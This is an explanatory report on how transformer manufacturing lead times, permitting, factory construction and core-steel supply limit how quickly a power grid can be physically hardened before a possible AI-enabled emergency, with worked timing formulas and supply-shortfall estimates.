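# Manufacturing lead times and permitting as limits on hardening physical infrastructure before an AI emergency

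## Why does physical hardening have to start before it is needed?

Hardening an electric grid means physically changing it so that it is harder to damage or quicker to restore. A utility might put a wall around a transformer, buy a spare, or fit a device that blocks damaging currents. Some of this work takes weeks, but much of it takes years, because factories build the heavy equipment to order, public authorities have to approve sites and routes, and a limited number of crews can install the equipment. An AI emergency is a crisis in which an AI system, or people using one, disrupts essential services on a large scale. It might come with far less warning than these projects need. RAND, an American policy institute, concludes in *Planning and Preparedness* that societies must develop the tools and plans for such a crisis long before it arrives. Two short formulas give a rough estimate of how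 early work on a power grid has to start.

### From the power plant to the socket

A power plant generates electricity at about 25,000 volts. A generator step-up transformer beside the plant raises the voltage for transmission, on some lines to as much as 765,000 volts. The University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability* explains that the same power needs less current at a higher voltage, so the wires can be thinner and cheaper, though they need more insulation. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation, a fenced site where transformers and switches change the voltage and route the power onward. Transformers there lower the voltage to between 4,000 and 13,000 volts for the distribution lines that run along streets. Small transformers near the customer lower it again, to the 120 volts that the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*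 gives for a typical American home.

A transformer is a tank of insulating oil with an iron core and copper windings inside. Current enters and leaves through bushings, which are insulated connectors on the tank. Large power transformers have a capacity of about 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more and weigh up to about 400 tons. Manufacturers usually build each one to a custom design.

A circuit breaker is a heavy switch that can cut off the current during a fault such as a short circuit. A protective relay, an electronic device that detects faults, signals the breaker to open. Snohomish PUD, a utility in Washington State, describes one type in its *Glossary*. This relay measures the current flowing into and out of a transformer, and isolates the transformer if the two stop matching.

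A substation fire in west London in March 2025 showed the value and the limits of this equipment. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that moisture had most likely got into a bushing on a transformer dating from 1968, which short-circuited and set the oil alight. The protection disconnected the transformer in about 110 milliseconds, a standby unit switched in automatically, and nobody lost power. But the fire damaged the transformer next door, and 28 minutes later its protection disconnected it too. The standby unit shared that transformer's circuit, so the substation lost its whole supply. The outage affected 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed.

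Within an hour, the local network company had reconnected about 42,000 of those customers, and by mid-morning it was feeding the site through lines from a neighboring substation. So relays and breakers can limit the damage in a fraction of a second, and a grid can route power around a burnt site in hours if neighboring substations are working. But the utility still needs a new transformer, and an attacker who hits several sites at once can disable the neighboring substations too.

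### What stops when the power does

All 16 sectors that the US government lists as critical, including water, health care, communications and information technology, depend on the grid, according to the National Academies' *Strategies for Reducing the Harmful Consequences from Loss of Grid Power*. Some water pumps have no backup generator because they are so large. After a few hours without power, the elevated tanks begin to run dry and pressure in the pipes falls. Sewage works often have several days of storage, after which untreated sewage may go into rivers. Utilities normally deal with this by reconnecting the pumps first, which is sensible in a local outage but a poor plan for a blackout across several states.

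Hospitals and data centers have generators, but these offer less protection than they appear to. About 1 percent of the diesel generators at nuclear plants fail to start on demand, and 15 percent fail after 24 hours of continuous running. Hospital generators, which generally get less maintenance, fail to start about ten times as often as the nuclear ones. The National Academies took these figures from work published in 2006 and 2016, so they may have changed. Generators also need fuel, which has to come by road from suppliers who may have no power either. Phone and internet networks need electricity at their exchanges and masts, and grid operators need those networks to direct repair crews, so a long blackout can slow repairs to the grid. NESO noted that even the short London outage affected a hospital, roads, railways and three data centers.

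### What an AI emergency could mean for the grid

One possible AI emergency is a cyberattack with physical effects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) outlines a case in which AI helps a small group, such as terrorists, take critical infrastructure offline or do lasting damage to it. The remedies it lists include redundant equipment, backup power for hospitals and plans for rapid repair. The first two are hardening in the sense used here, and repairs require parts.

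Skilled hackers can already reach equipment of this kind. On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They damaged the built-in software of controllers at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. Operators lost remote control of those substations, but the farms kept generating and there was no blackout. The attackers also targeted a large heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, where security software blocked the destructive code. In August CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had targeted a second such plant.

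For now, AI lets attackers work faster and with less skill. Security specialists told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI cuts the time and expertise needed to understand specialized equipment, but that the weaknesses themselves are old. In the same month, NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned with other agencies of AI-generated scripts aimed at a common family of industrial controllers in energy, water and other sectors, and listed equipment damage among the possible results. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that when the security company Frenos tested ten AI models at planning attacks on industrial systems, the best of them succeeded in most attempts. The test measured planning rather than the ability to damage equipment, and real attacks had caused only limited disruption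 by late August. Still, the trend gives utilities little reason to expect disruption to stay limited.

People on the ground could also carry out sabotage, with AI helping to choose targets or coordinate the attackers. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a workplace-safety guide, notes that substations are typically unoccupied, which is partly why they are exposed to sabotage.

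An emergency could also cut a utility off from its communications and suppliers, even if no substation is damaged. In guidance quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has told operators to assume that their telecoms, internet, vendors and service providers will be unreliable in a conflict. A utility that waits for the emergency before ordering equipment may be unable to reach the factory, or the factory may have no power.

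The amount of warning would depend partly on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may last days or decades. If it is short, dangerous abilities could arrive before a utility finishes even the paperwork for a project it began at the first clear sign of danger.

### How long one site takes

Hardening a single substation begins with a decision and the money to carry it out. *How a Substation Happens*, a textbook chapter by the utility engineers Burke and Sahazizian, covers need, budgeting and financing before design. Engineering comes next, when the utility settles the layout and writes a specification that a manufacturer can build to. The utility then needs permits and equipment. Procurement is ordering the equipment and waiting for it, and the lead time is the wait from order to delivery. During construction, crews pour foundations,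 bring in the equipment and connect it. Testing then checks that the equipment works properly with everything around it before crews switch it on.

Some of these stages can run side by side. Once the specification exists, the utility can apply for permits and place its order in the same week, and construction has to wait for whichever takes longer. The finishing date therefore depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the one before:

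**total time = engineering + the longer of permitting and procurement + construction and testing**

The clock starts once the money is there. Time spent arguing over whether to do the work comes on top.

Suppose a project needs a new power transformer, and engineering takes 6 months, permits take 12, and installation with testing takes 6. The average lead time for power transformers was 128 weeks, or about 29 months, in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. If permitting happens while the transformer is on order, the total is 6 + 29 + 6, or about 41 months.

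Halving the permit time from 12 months to 6 would leave the total at 41 months, because the transformer would arrive no sooner. The permit would arrive 23 months before the transformer instead of 17.

That result depends on when the utility orders, however, and the picture changes if it orders at some other point:

| When the utility orders the transformer | Total with 12 months of permits | Total with 6 months of permits |
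|---|---|---|
| When engineering ends | 41 months | 41 months |
| Only after the permit arrives | 53 months | 47 months |
| On the first day, to a standard design | 35 months | 35 months |
| No order needed, a suitable one is in stock | 24 months | 18 months |

If the utility waits for the permit before ordering equipment, the two waits add up, and every month cut from permitting shortens the project by a month. Utilities often order this late. According to Cal Advocates, the office that represents ratepayers before California's utility regulator, most procurement for transmission projects happens in the construction phase, after the regulator has approved them. Ordering a custom transformer sooner risks customers' money on a site the utility may never get permission to use. But it lets the two waits overlap, so a faster permit doesn't shorten the project if the transformer takes longer to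 arrive. Wood Mackenzie found that developers and utilities were reserving factory slots increasingly far ahead. If a transformer is already in stock, permitting becomes the longest wait, and speeding it up shortens the project again.

Faster permits also help when the permit takes longer than the equipment, but only until the equipment becomes the longer wait. With a 36-month permit, the same project takes 48 months. Halving the permit time to 18 months reduces the total to 41 months, a saving of 7 months rather than 18, because the project must still wait 29 months for the transformer. National Grid says Britain's consent process for nationally significant projects takes about 18 months from application to decision, which is also shorter than the transformer wait. Transformer waits can be much longer than average. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that PwC analysts put them at up to four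 years for high-capacity units, and a four-year wait would extend the example project to 60 months.

### From one site to a country

Finishing one substation protects one substation. For a whole country the useful measure is coverage, the share of the sites needing a protection that have it installed and working. If work on the program starts at time zero, coverage at time *t* is roughly

$$c(t) = \frac{r\,(t - L)}{N}$$

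held between 0 and 1. Here *L* is the time to the first finished site, *r* is the number of sites finished per year after that, and *N* is the number of sites that need the protection.

In another illustrative case, a country has 500 sites to harden. The first is ready after the 41 months (3.4 years) worked out above, and the country finishes 50 per year from then on. Until then coverage is zero, however much money the country has spent. After five years coverage is about 16 percent, and the last site is ready after 13.4 years.

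Planners can speed up hardening by finishing more sites each year or by getting the first site ready sooner. The better choice depends on how much warning they have. Doubling the rate to 100 sites a year raises coverage at year five from 16 to 32 percent, while getting the first site ready a year sooner raises it only to 26 percent. But if the emergency comes at year three, doubling the rate achieves nothing, because no site is finished yet, while getting the first site ready a year sooner gives about 6 percent coverage. Doubling the rate is the better choice only if the emergency comes more than a year after the first site would otherwise have been finished.

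The formula is crude because real programs start slowly and speed up, and utilities that share the same few factories cannot all raise their rates at once. The formula also treats every site as equally important, which probably makes the early years look worse than they would be, because a sensible utility would start with the substations whose loss would do the most harm.

Keeping protections installed and working also requires upgrading old sites and maintaining their equipment. National Grid's current fire standards for substations call for distance or physical barriers between oil-filled equipment. North Hyde had neither, because it was built before those standards applied and nobody had added them since. A 2018 test had also found moisture in one of the failed transformer's bushings, at a level that indicated an imminent fault under the company's own guidance. The company recorded the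 reading but did not act on it.

By the same formula, work has to begin at least *L* + *cN*/*r* years before an emergency to reach coverage *c* in time. In the illustrative country, protecting half the sites means starting about 8.4 years ahead.

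## Why does a large power transformer take years to arrive?

In the worked example above, the 29-month wait for a transformer was longer than all the other stages combined. By a rough estimate, the order was waiting for its turn at a full factory for more than half of that time. In a crisis, a government could move one urgent order to the front of the queue, but the factory would still need months to design and build the unit.

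### From specification to switch-on

To order a transformer, a utility's engineers first specify the input and output voltages, the capacity in MVA, and limits on things like size, weight and energy losses. The utility then asks manufacturers for bids, but normally only those it has already approved. A 2014 U.S. Department of Energy review found that approval can take several years, because the buyer first audits the factory's production and quality control. Each approved manufacturer designs a transformer to meet the specification and offers a price that includes services such as transport, installation and a warranty. Lead times exclude all of these steps because they are measured from when the manufacturer receives the order.

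The buyer then waits for a production slot. If a factory builds 40 large transformers a year and already has 60 on order, it will not start on a new order for about 18 months. If it receives 50 orders a year, each year the backlog grows by 10 units, which adds three months to the wait. Some buyers now pay a premium for a slot before they have chosen a site, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*.

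As the production slot approaches, the manufacturer's engineers complete the design. They balance the cost of copper, steel and oil against the energy the transformer will waste in service, and keep it light enough for the plant to lift and the delivery route to carry. The buyer checks and approves the drawings. Workers then cut thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel and stack them into a core. They use thin sheets because the changing magnetic field would drive wasteful currents through a solid block. Other workers wind insulated copper conductors into coils, which usually fit over the legs of the core.

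The core and coils then go into a dryer, because moisture weakens the insulation. The plant has to finish the steel tank before the drying ends, or the insulation will start absorbing water from the air again. Assembly needs a very clean room, since even a little dust or moisture can impair the finished unit. After the crew lowers the core and coils into the tank and fills it with oil, engineers check the voltage ratio, the power rating and the impedance, which is the transformer's opposition to current. They also test the insulation at voltages well above normal service levels. If the unit fails, the plant may have to take it apart.

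Workers drain a large transformer's oil and remove its radiators and bushings before shipping it, but it is still too heavy for ordinary rail freight, which has a limit of around 100 tons. It travels on a Schnabel car, a rail wagon in two halves with the load slung between them. North America had only about 30 of these in 2014, according to the Department of Energy. A road journey needs a permit from every state on the route, and officials may want to inspect the bridges first. One trailer in the department's review is 70 feet long, has 192 wheels and takes up two lanes.

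The lead time ends at delivery. The utility's crew must then refit the bushings and radiators, refill the tank with oil and repeat many of the tests before connecting the transformer to the grid.

### How much of the wait is queue

Published durations for individual steps are scarce, but older lead times suggest roughly how long the work takes when factories are less busy. According to the Department of Energy's review, manufacturing takes more than six months. In 2010 the average time from order to delivery was 5 to 12 months for American factories and 6 to 16 months for foreign ones. POWER, an American trade magazine, reports lead times of 30 to 60 weeks for the years just before the pandemic, depending on size, specification and whether the factory had built the design before.

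Those figures already include some queueing, so 30 to 60 weeks is a fairly generous allowance for designing, building and shipping a transformer. Subtracting this from the 128-week average leaves 68 to 98 weeks, which suggests that between half and three-quarters of the wait is spent in the queue. The estimate is too high if the shortages of parts and skilled workers that manufacturers complain of have also slowed production.

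An order moved to the front of the queue would therefore still take roughly 7 to 14 months to arrive, and other buyers would wait longer. Prioritizing orders might be worthwhile for a few vital substations, but it would do little for a country that had lost dozens of transformers, because the replacements would all need the same manufacturing slots.

The queue formed because demand rose much faster than output. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand for generator step-up transformers nearly quadrupled and demand for power transformers more than doubled, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), written with a clean-energy industry group. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, attributed the demand to the electrification of industry and transport, renewable energy, and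 data centers for AI. So the growth of AI, which might one day cause an emergency, is already lengthening the wait for transformers that a damaged grid would need.

### Why nearly every unit is a new design

A large power transformer is about the size of a two-story house, and factories do not mass-produce it, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). In *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026), Andre Pereira, who manages the US Department of Energy's transformer program, puts the average at about 1.3 units per design. This means that factories build at least 70 percent of designs only once.

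Large power transformers vary partly because the grid runs at many different voltages. The Department of Energy's 2014 review lists a typical transformer that links 230,000-volt and 115,000-volt lines, has a capacity of 300 MVA, and weighs about 170 tons. It also lists a generator step-up transformer that raises 13,800 volts to 345,000 and weighs about 185 tons. The two have the same capacity, but neither could replace the other because their voltages differ. Even two transformers with matching voltages may differ in their impedance, the position of their bushings, or the space they need on the site.

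Buyers can also save money by paying for a tailored design that wastes less energy under the load they expect, since a transformer may run for 40 years. But the manufacturer then has to repeat the engineering for almost every order and has little chance to automate the work. In its draft report to the US president, *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of infrastructure executives, lists the lack of standard designs among the obstacles to mass production.

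### How the wait grew

American buyers waited an average of about 50 weeks for a power transformer in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie analysts Chopra and Boucher in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Most of the increase came before the end of 2023, when POWER reported averages of 120 to 130 weeks. EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that average waits for power transformers and generator step-up units have stayed above 100 weeks since 2023.

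Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, the source of the 128-week average, is still the most detailed public one. The average lead time for generator step-up units was 143 weeks, which the trade press usually reports as 144. The averages had fallen since the previous quarter, by about 10 weeks for power transformers and 4 weeks for generator step-up units. No newer public average on the same basis seems to have replaced these figures. Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, still cited the survey in an article that uses price data from May 2026.

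In a January interview with S&P Global, *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the chief executive of Hitachi Energy cited waits of up to 40 months. In May, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) put lead times at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. The same month, PwC gave a figure of up to four years for high-capacity units.

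| Date | What the figure covers | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Average, American factories | 5–12 months | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 2021 | Average | about 50 weeks (12 months) | Chopra and Boucher |
| Late 2023 | Average, large units | 120–130 weeks (28–30 months) | POWER |
| 2024 | Average | about 120 weeks (28 months) | Chopra and Boucher |
| Early 2025 | Average, power transformers | 138 weeks (32 months) | Wood Mackenzie |
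| Early 2025 | Average, generator step-up units | 148 weeks (34 months) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Mid-2025 | Average, power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Mid-2025 | Average, generator step-up units | 143 weeks (33 months) | Wood Mackenzie |
| January 2026 | Longest waits, according to a manufacturer | up to 40 months | S&P Global |
| May 2026 | Most units | over 12 months | Rystad Energy |
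| May 2026 | Largest units | over 24 months | Rystad Energy |
| May 2026 | Longest waits, high-capacity units | up to four years | ESS News |

The 2026 rows don't show whether the average lead time has gone up or down since the 2025 survey. Rystad Energy gives lower limits, and units that all take more than 12 months could easily average 29 months. PwC and Hitachi Energy give upper limits.

### Why the figures disagree

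Wood Mackenzie averages lead times by transformer type, not by voltage or other specifications. A small transformer for a local substation and a 400-ton one for a main transmission line can therefore fall under the same 128-week average. The substations whose loss would do the most harm tend to have the largest transformers, so a planner who uses the average for them will probably order too late.

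Quoted lead times for large transformers are well above the averages. Utility Dive, a news site for the power industry, cited a Wood Mackenzie range of 80 to 120 weeks for larger units. In the same article, a manager at Hitachi Energy gave three to six years for transmission-scale units, with specialized ones taking longest. Even three years, or 156 weeks, exceeds the top of Wood Mackenzie's range. The manager was describing the larger units at one company, which may have a longer backlog than most.

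A quote is a forecast for a transformer ordered today, while a transformer that arrives today was ordered two or three years ago, and its wait reflects the queue at that time. New quotes are therefore longer than recent buyers' waits when queues are growing, and shorter when queues are shrinking. Someone who orders in December 2026 and gets a four-year quote should expect delivery in December 2030, regardless of how long last month's deliveries took.

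The longest waits are poor evidence about the market as a whole. Chopra and Boucher gave a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units in 2024, when the average was about 120 weeks, and the National Infrastructure Advisory Council treated 210 weeks as the extreme. The council also heard of one American factory that was quoting five years. But waits that long occurred before the present shortage. The Department of Energy's 2014 review mentions extreme cases of up to five years, when a manufacturer could not get a key part or the order needed a lot of new engineering.

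Geography explains some of the rest. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed leading companies worldwide in 2024 and found that average lead times for large power transformers and cables had almost doubled since 2021. In the United States, the average for transformers had more than doubled. The IEA also found waits of up to four years for large units, so the wait PwC gives for 2026 is not new.

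Average lead times work for estimating how fast a national program could go. For a single critical site with an unusual transformer, a written quote is much better. Without one, three to four years is a safer assumption than two and a half.

### Bushings, breakers and switchgear

Bushings have the longest wait of the transformer components with recent figures. In 2014 an industry source told the Department of Energy that high-voltage bushings could take up to five months. Bahadir Basdere, who runs the bushing manufacturer Trench Group, estimated up to two years, depending on voltage and specification, in POWER's August 2026 interview *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*.

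Bushings are usually tailored to the transformer, and the factory cannot finish the transformer without them. If the factory ordered bushings only when design work began, a two-year wait for them would delay a transformer that it could otherwise build in about a year. Basdere said that large transformer manufacturers now sign agreements to reserve bushing production in advance. His own company has a similar problem further up the supply chain with insulators, and it bought another firm's insulator-making assets to secure a supply. An emergency program that gave an order priority at the transformer factory could still stall if the bushing and insulator makers did not prioritize that order too.

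Switchgear, the assemblies of switches and breakers that control and protect circuits, arrives much sooner. Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time at 44 weeks (about 10 months) in mid-2025, down from 47 weeks the quarter before. In the earlier example where a transformer was already in stock, that wait would end before the 12-month permitting process did, so switchgear would delay the project only if permitting took less than 10 months.

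Lead times for high-voltage circuit breakers are harder to establish. Wood Mackenzie tracks circuit breaker lead times for its subscribers but left them out of its public summary. The summary shows American demand for the high-voltage type rising 68 percent between 2019 and 2025. A utility that needs new breakers should get a quote before assuming they will arrive before the transformer.

Smaller equipment can also become scarce quickly. The average wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the ground-level cabinets that serve larger buildings, rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter of 2025. Wire and cable took about 14 weeks to arrive.

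### Is there really a shortage?

Some people in the industry think buyers cause much of the delay. Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from factories in several countries, said in POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the initial drawings. According to Tarver, utilities keep going back to the same large manufacturers, and their rules and approved lists stop other suppliers from reaching anyone with the authority to choose them. He also said that manufacturers exaggerate material shortages to raise prices.

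Tarver earns 12 to 15 percent on top of the factory price, so he has an interest in persuading utilities to look beyond their usual suppliers. POWER found the claim hard to check and noted that many utilities have legitimate limits, such as testing standards, cybersecurity requirements and rules on domestic content. In *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, Dunlop (2026), a company president, describes the delays as partly a procurement problem but also says that manufacturers cannot build and deliver equipment fast enough.

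Part of the gap between Tarver's figure and the averages arises because Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order, while Tarver counts from approval of the drawings. If design and approval added six months, Tarver's total would be 18 to 20 months, still well below the average of 29. Rystad Energy's figure of over 12 months for most units makes that total believable for an ordinary transformer, but it is much less believable for the largest ones, which Rystad Energy puts at over 24 months.

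Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that suppliers' margins on power transformers had risen fourfold. This fits Tarver's complaint about pricing, but it does not show whether the shortage is real, because suppliers can raise their margins either in a real shortage or when buyers refuse to consider anyone else.

Demand for power transformers in Europe and North America reached about 914 gigavolt-amperes in 2025 (one is 1,000 MVA), while factories there could supply 566, or about 62 percent, according to McKinsey estimates reported in GreentechLead's *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (2026). Imports covered part of the difference, but some demand went unmet. This is evidence against the claim that there is no shortage, but it doesn't show how much more the two regions could have imported if buyers had approved more foreign factories.

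There is a shortage, but its size is less certain. Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30 percent shortfall in American supply of power transformers for 2025, and its deficit calculations include the backlog of orders. Companies that reserve manufacturing slots before they have sites add to that backlog, even though some of their projects may never go ahead. Ordering early is sensible for each buyer, but it makes the queue longer for everyone and makes the shortage look somewhat worse than it is.

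Tarver's criticism of utilities' habits is more convincing than the claim that nothing is scarce. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that custom designs slow factories down, and a short list of approved suppliers keeps a utility from using spare capacity elsewhere. However, federal policy also narrows the choice of suppliers. Federal rules discourage Chinese-linked equipment in projects that depend on certain tax credits, and tariffs raise the price of imports.

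A single utility that accepted a standard design and approved more manufacturers could probably save several months, perhaps close to a year, on an ordinary transformer. If every utility did the same, the free production slots would soon fill, and the saving would shrink to what came from the extra output that standard designs and newly approved factories made possible. Utilities would also need to start before an emergency, because approving a new manufacturer can take several years, which may be longer than the wait it is meant to avoid.

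## Can factories catch up with demand?

Manufacturers are building more transformer factories, but a new one takes about three years to start producing. The big plants that Hitachi Energy announced in 2025 and 2026 will open in 2028 and 2029. If an emergency came before then, the United States would have to repair its grid with transformers from little more than the factories it has today, plus whatever it could import.

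### Three years to build a factory

In September 2026, Hitachi Energy announced plans to spend $528 million on a transformer plant in Gallman, Mississippi (Pattanaik, 2026, *Hitachi Energy to build $528m transformer plant in Mississippi, US*). Construction will begin late in 2026 and production will start in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). The plant will be more than twice the size of one the company already runs six miles away.

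The Gallman plant will make transformers rated from 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230,000 volts, according to *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026). Large power transformers start at about 100 MVA, so the plant will make only the smaller of these. The two 300-MVA transformers described earlier are too big for it, and the one that feeds a 345,000-volt line also exceeds its voltage limit. It also won't make transformers for the 500,000-volt and 765,000-volt lines. It could still help indirectly if factories that make both sizes pass their smaller orders to it and use the freed time to build larger ones.

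Hitachi Energy is building a separate plant for large transformers in South Boston, Virginia. Virginia's governor announced the $457 million project on September 4, 2025 (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Landmark Investment by Hitachi Energy*, 2025), and the company broke ground almost ten months later, on June 29, 2026 (Hitachi Energy, 2026). The plant should start operating in the second half of 2028 (E&E News, *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*), which is 34 to 39 months after the announcement, if there are no delays.

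A transformer factory needs cranes that can lift hundreds of tons, winding machines, ovens big enough to dry a whole core with its coils, and a test bay with its own high-voltage supply. Much of this machinery is specialized and has its own lead times, which manufacturers seldom publish. The Virginia schedule leaves two to two and a half years in total to construct the building, equip it and train the first workers.

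The test bay can limit a transformer factory's output even when the rest of the factory has spare capacity, because no buyer will accept an untested transformer. If each transformer occupies the bay for a week, a factory with one bay can finish at most about 50 a year, however many coils its workers can wind.

Winding the coils of a large transformer still takes a lot of skilled handwork, and a mistake may not show up until the final tests. Hitachi Energy expects about 825 long-term jobs at South Boston. Experienced winders can train new ones, but the plants they came from lose some of their output while they teach.

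To raise output, a factory also needs more parts from its suppliers. Hitachi Energy (2025) is spending $106 million on a plant in Alamo, Tennessee, that makes bushings and other components. Adding to an existing factory can cost much less than building one. GE Vernova, another large manufacturer, is spending $34.5 million to expand transformer production in Louisiana (Lutz, 2026). That is about a fifteenth of the cost of the Gallman factory, though it presumably adds much less capacity.

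Manufacturers also worry about building too much. A factory that opens in 2029 needs customers for decades, and some of today's orders are slots reserved for projects that may never go ahead. If data center construction slowed, those orders could disappear just as the new plants opened. But a manufacturer that expands too little still has a full order book and high margins. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to be cautious, even though a country preparing for an emergency would want them to build spare capacity.

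Even a large expansion takes years to shorten the queue. The factory in the earlier example builds 40 large transformers a year, receives 50 orders and has 60 waiting, so a new customer waits about 18 months. Suppose its owner decides today to raise output to 60 a year, and the expansion takes three years. By then 90 orders are waiting. A new customer still waits 18 months at the higher rate, and the backlog then falls by only 10 orders a year.

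### One mill for the core steel

The core of a large transformer is made of grain-oriented electrical steel. Nearly all of the steel's crystals point the same way, so it magnetizes easily in that direction and wastes little energy when the field reverses. Only one mill in the United States makes it, as Tuddenham (2026) notes in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Cleveland-Cliffs owns the mill, which is in Butler, Pennsylvania. A serious fire or cyberattack there would leave American transformer factories relying on stocks and imports.

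Transformer manufacturers and Cleveland-Cliffs disagree about whether the company's mill makes the right grades of steel. The best grades are thinner, have better-aligned crystals and lose less energy. Some manufacturers have argued in federal trade proceedings that they cannot get enough of these grades in the United States and have to import them. Cleveland-Cliffs maintains that it can meet the need. Both could be partly right, since a mill may be able to make a grade without making enough of it for every customer.

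The dispute matters a lot for ordinary purchases, because small losses add up over a transformer's life. It would matter less in an emergency. A transformer with a poorer core still works, but it wastes more energy unless the core is made bigger and heavier. A utility that has lost a substation would probably accept the waste. The extra weight could be a bigger problem for units already near the limit of what a road or railway can carry. Switching grades also means redoing part of the design.

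Large transformers also compete for core steel with the small distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings. The U.S. Department of Energy finalized new efficiency standards for distribution transformers in April 2024, and they take effect in 2029. In 2026 the department asked for comments on possible changes, after an April 20 presidential finding that distribution transformers and electrical core steel are essential to national defense and that domestic capacity is limited. Utility Dive quoted Andrew deLaski, who runs an organization that supports efficiency standards, saying he knew of nobody who had asked for a change. Looser standards might reduce demand for the best steel but would not add a second mill.

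### How short could supply fall by 2030?

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Johns Hopkins University researchers Yao and Dvorkin (2026) estimate how much of its needed electrical equipment the United States could obtain by 2030. They cover transformers, the electronics that connect solar farms, wind farms and batteries to the grid, and the power equipment in data centers and vehicle chargers. They measure capacity in gigavolt-amperes (GVA).

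Their stock-and-flow model first works out how much equipment the country needs each year. It treats each year's installations as a group that ages together. The share of a group that has failed by age *t* is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

where *α* sets how long the equipment lasts and *β* sets how tightly failures cluster around that age. With the study's more optimistic values for transformers, half have failed by about 46 years. With the pessimistic values, half have failed by about 39. The total that the country must install in year *y* is then

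$$TC(y) = C(y) + \sum_{k=1}^{y-1} TC(k)\,\Delta F(y-k)$$

Here *C*(*y*) is the new equipment that growth requires, and the sum is the replacements for equipment that fails that year. *TC*(*k*) is the amount installed in year *k*, and *ΔF* is the share of it that fails at its current age. The model assumes that each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 GVA of transformers: 1.1 to step up the voltage at the power plant, 2.25 on the transmission system and 2.32 in local distribution.

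The researchers then convert equipment into metal, using published lists of what each type contains:

| Equipment | Steel (tons per GVA) | Copper (tons per GVA) | Aluminum (tons per GVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid transformers | 1,030 | 66 | 16 |
| Data center transformers | 446 | 280 | 130 |
| Data center backup power units | 442 | 70 | 86 |
| Solar inverters | 2,640 | 370 | 30 |
| Vehicle charging equipment | 353 | 307 | 265 |

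Data center transformers use more than four times as much copper per unit of capacity as grid transformers, so the two compete for copper even when different factories make them.

To estimate supply, Yao and Dvorkin use a database of trade between industries and countries. They trace the metals that reach makers of electrical machinery and assign 4.6 percent of them to the equipment in the study, a share taken from US manufacturing statistics. The model first allocates this metal to complete sets of equipment, in the proportions the grid needs. When no more sets can be completed, the remaining metal goes first to grid transformers, then to equipment for power generation, and then to equipment for data centers and vehicle chargers.

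In the baseline scenario, electricity demand grows 1.8 percent a year and 33 million electric vehicles are on the road by 2030. In the high-growth scenario, demand grows 2.8 percent a year, 42 million electric vehicles are on the road by 2030, and more of the planned data centers get built. Yao and Dvorkin also tested the high-growth case with shorter equipment lifetimes and with a trade disruption that cuts metal supplies from countries outside a list of allies and neighbors by 70 percent. In another test, utilities need 10 percent fewer transformers because they monitor existing ones and safely load them more heavily.

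| Scenario | Shortfall in 2030, all equipment | Shortfall in 2030, grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 GVA (16.0%) | none |
| High growth | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter lifetimes | 274 GVA (28.6%) | 93 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, trade disruption | 343 GVA (36.2%) | 185 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth, transformers loaded more heavily | 194 GVA (22.3%) | 33 GVA (5.0%) |

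Assuming shorter transformer lifetimes slightly reduces the shortfall, because more old transformers would already have failed before 2025 and fewer would need replacing in the years the model covers.

Copper is the first material to run out. In the baseline scenario, the equipment uses 78 percent of the available copper in 2026 and all of it from 2027 onward. The change is abrupt because total equipment demand in the model almost doubles in one year, from 254 to 504 GVA. If real demand grows more smoothly, the shortage should arrive more gradually. Steel and nickel come close to their limits by 2030. In the high-growth scenario, giving equipment makers 6.75 percent more copper reduces the shortfall only from 28.5 to 26.0 percent, because steel then runs out.

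The 4.6 percent share affects the estimated shortfall more. It ranged from 4.15 to 4.99 percent over ten years of data, and the high-growth shortfall would be 36.7 percent at the low end of that range and 21.4 percent at the high end.

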